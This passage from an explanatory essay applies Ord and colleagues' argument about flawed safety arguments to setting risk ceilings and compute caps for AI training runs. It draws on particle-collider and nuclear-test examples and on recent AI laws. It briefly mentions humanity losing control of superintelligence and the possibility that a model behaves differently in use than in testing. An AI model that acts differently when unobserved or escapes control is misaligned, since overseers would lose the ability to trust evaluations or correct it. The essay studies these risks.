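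Ord and colleagues turn this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

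The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on the arithmetic. The RHIC strangelet analysis needed around 30 steps. Even if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the risk the analysis was supposed to bound.

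The model or the underlying theory can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. When the RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the cosmic-ray argument overlooked survivorship, the same problem that complicates the safety record of AI models. The risk was still tiny after their correction, but the original argument had not established that.

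Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error in a risk estimate could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. But if a report claims a risk of one in a billion, the true risk can be only very slightly lower, while it could be much higher. They also consider the objection that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to such a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one.

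The formula also limits what a probability floor can do. A reported risk of one in a billion is below a floor of one in a million, but the overall probability in the example above is slightly higher than that floor.

### A ceiling for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has reportedly suggested a limit of about one in 100 million a year for the risk of human extinction from AI. Ord's estimate of 10% over a century averages about one in 1,000 a year, which is 100,000 times that limit. In 2025 Tegmark and three co-authors proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build superintelligence ends in humanity losing control. Tegmark's own estimate of that probability is above 90%.

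Lawmakers have been more willing to define a catastrophe than to specify an acceptable chance of one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no maximum probability, requiring only that a risk be "foreseeable and material". Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

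Choosing a floor is less urgent because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But a floor could still make a big difference to the last few cuts in a cap, where the probabilities are tiny.

A ceiling raises the question of how anyone could show that a training run complies. Suppose that if the safety argument for a run is flawed, there is a 1% chance that the run causes a catastrophe. This figure is invented, but it is hard to defend a much lower one for a system that people understand far less well than colliding particles. The argument then has to be at least this reliable:

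| Risk ceiling | Highest tolerable chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

If a single argument can achieve about one in 1,000 at best, inspectors could credibly certify a risk of one in 100,000, but not one in a million. A developer's own calculation might give a much smaller number, but that number would mostly reflect confidence in the calculation.

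Independent arguments can improve on this. The main safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three in sequence: black holes should evaporate, any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, and any that lasted and shed their charge would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, which would be enough for the last row of the table. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate it. For AI, though, separate safety arguments are likely to share weaknesses. They may depend on the same tests, or on the same assumption that a model behaves in use as it did in testing.

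A lower cap makes certification easier only if it also makes a mistake less dangerous. A one-second run on a phone can be shown to be safe without a 30-step argument, and the danger would be small even if the argument were bad. It is unclear how quickly the danger from a mistake falls as the cap drops from 10^24 FLOP to that level. If the possibility of error added one in 100,000 to the risk under every cap, a risk ceiling of one in 10,000 would allow a cap of 9 × 10^23 FLOP in the illustrative model instead of 10^24, and no cap, however low, would meet a ceiling of one in a million.
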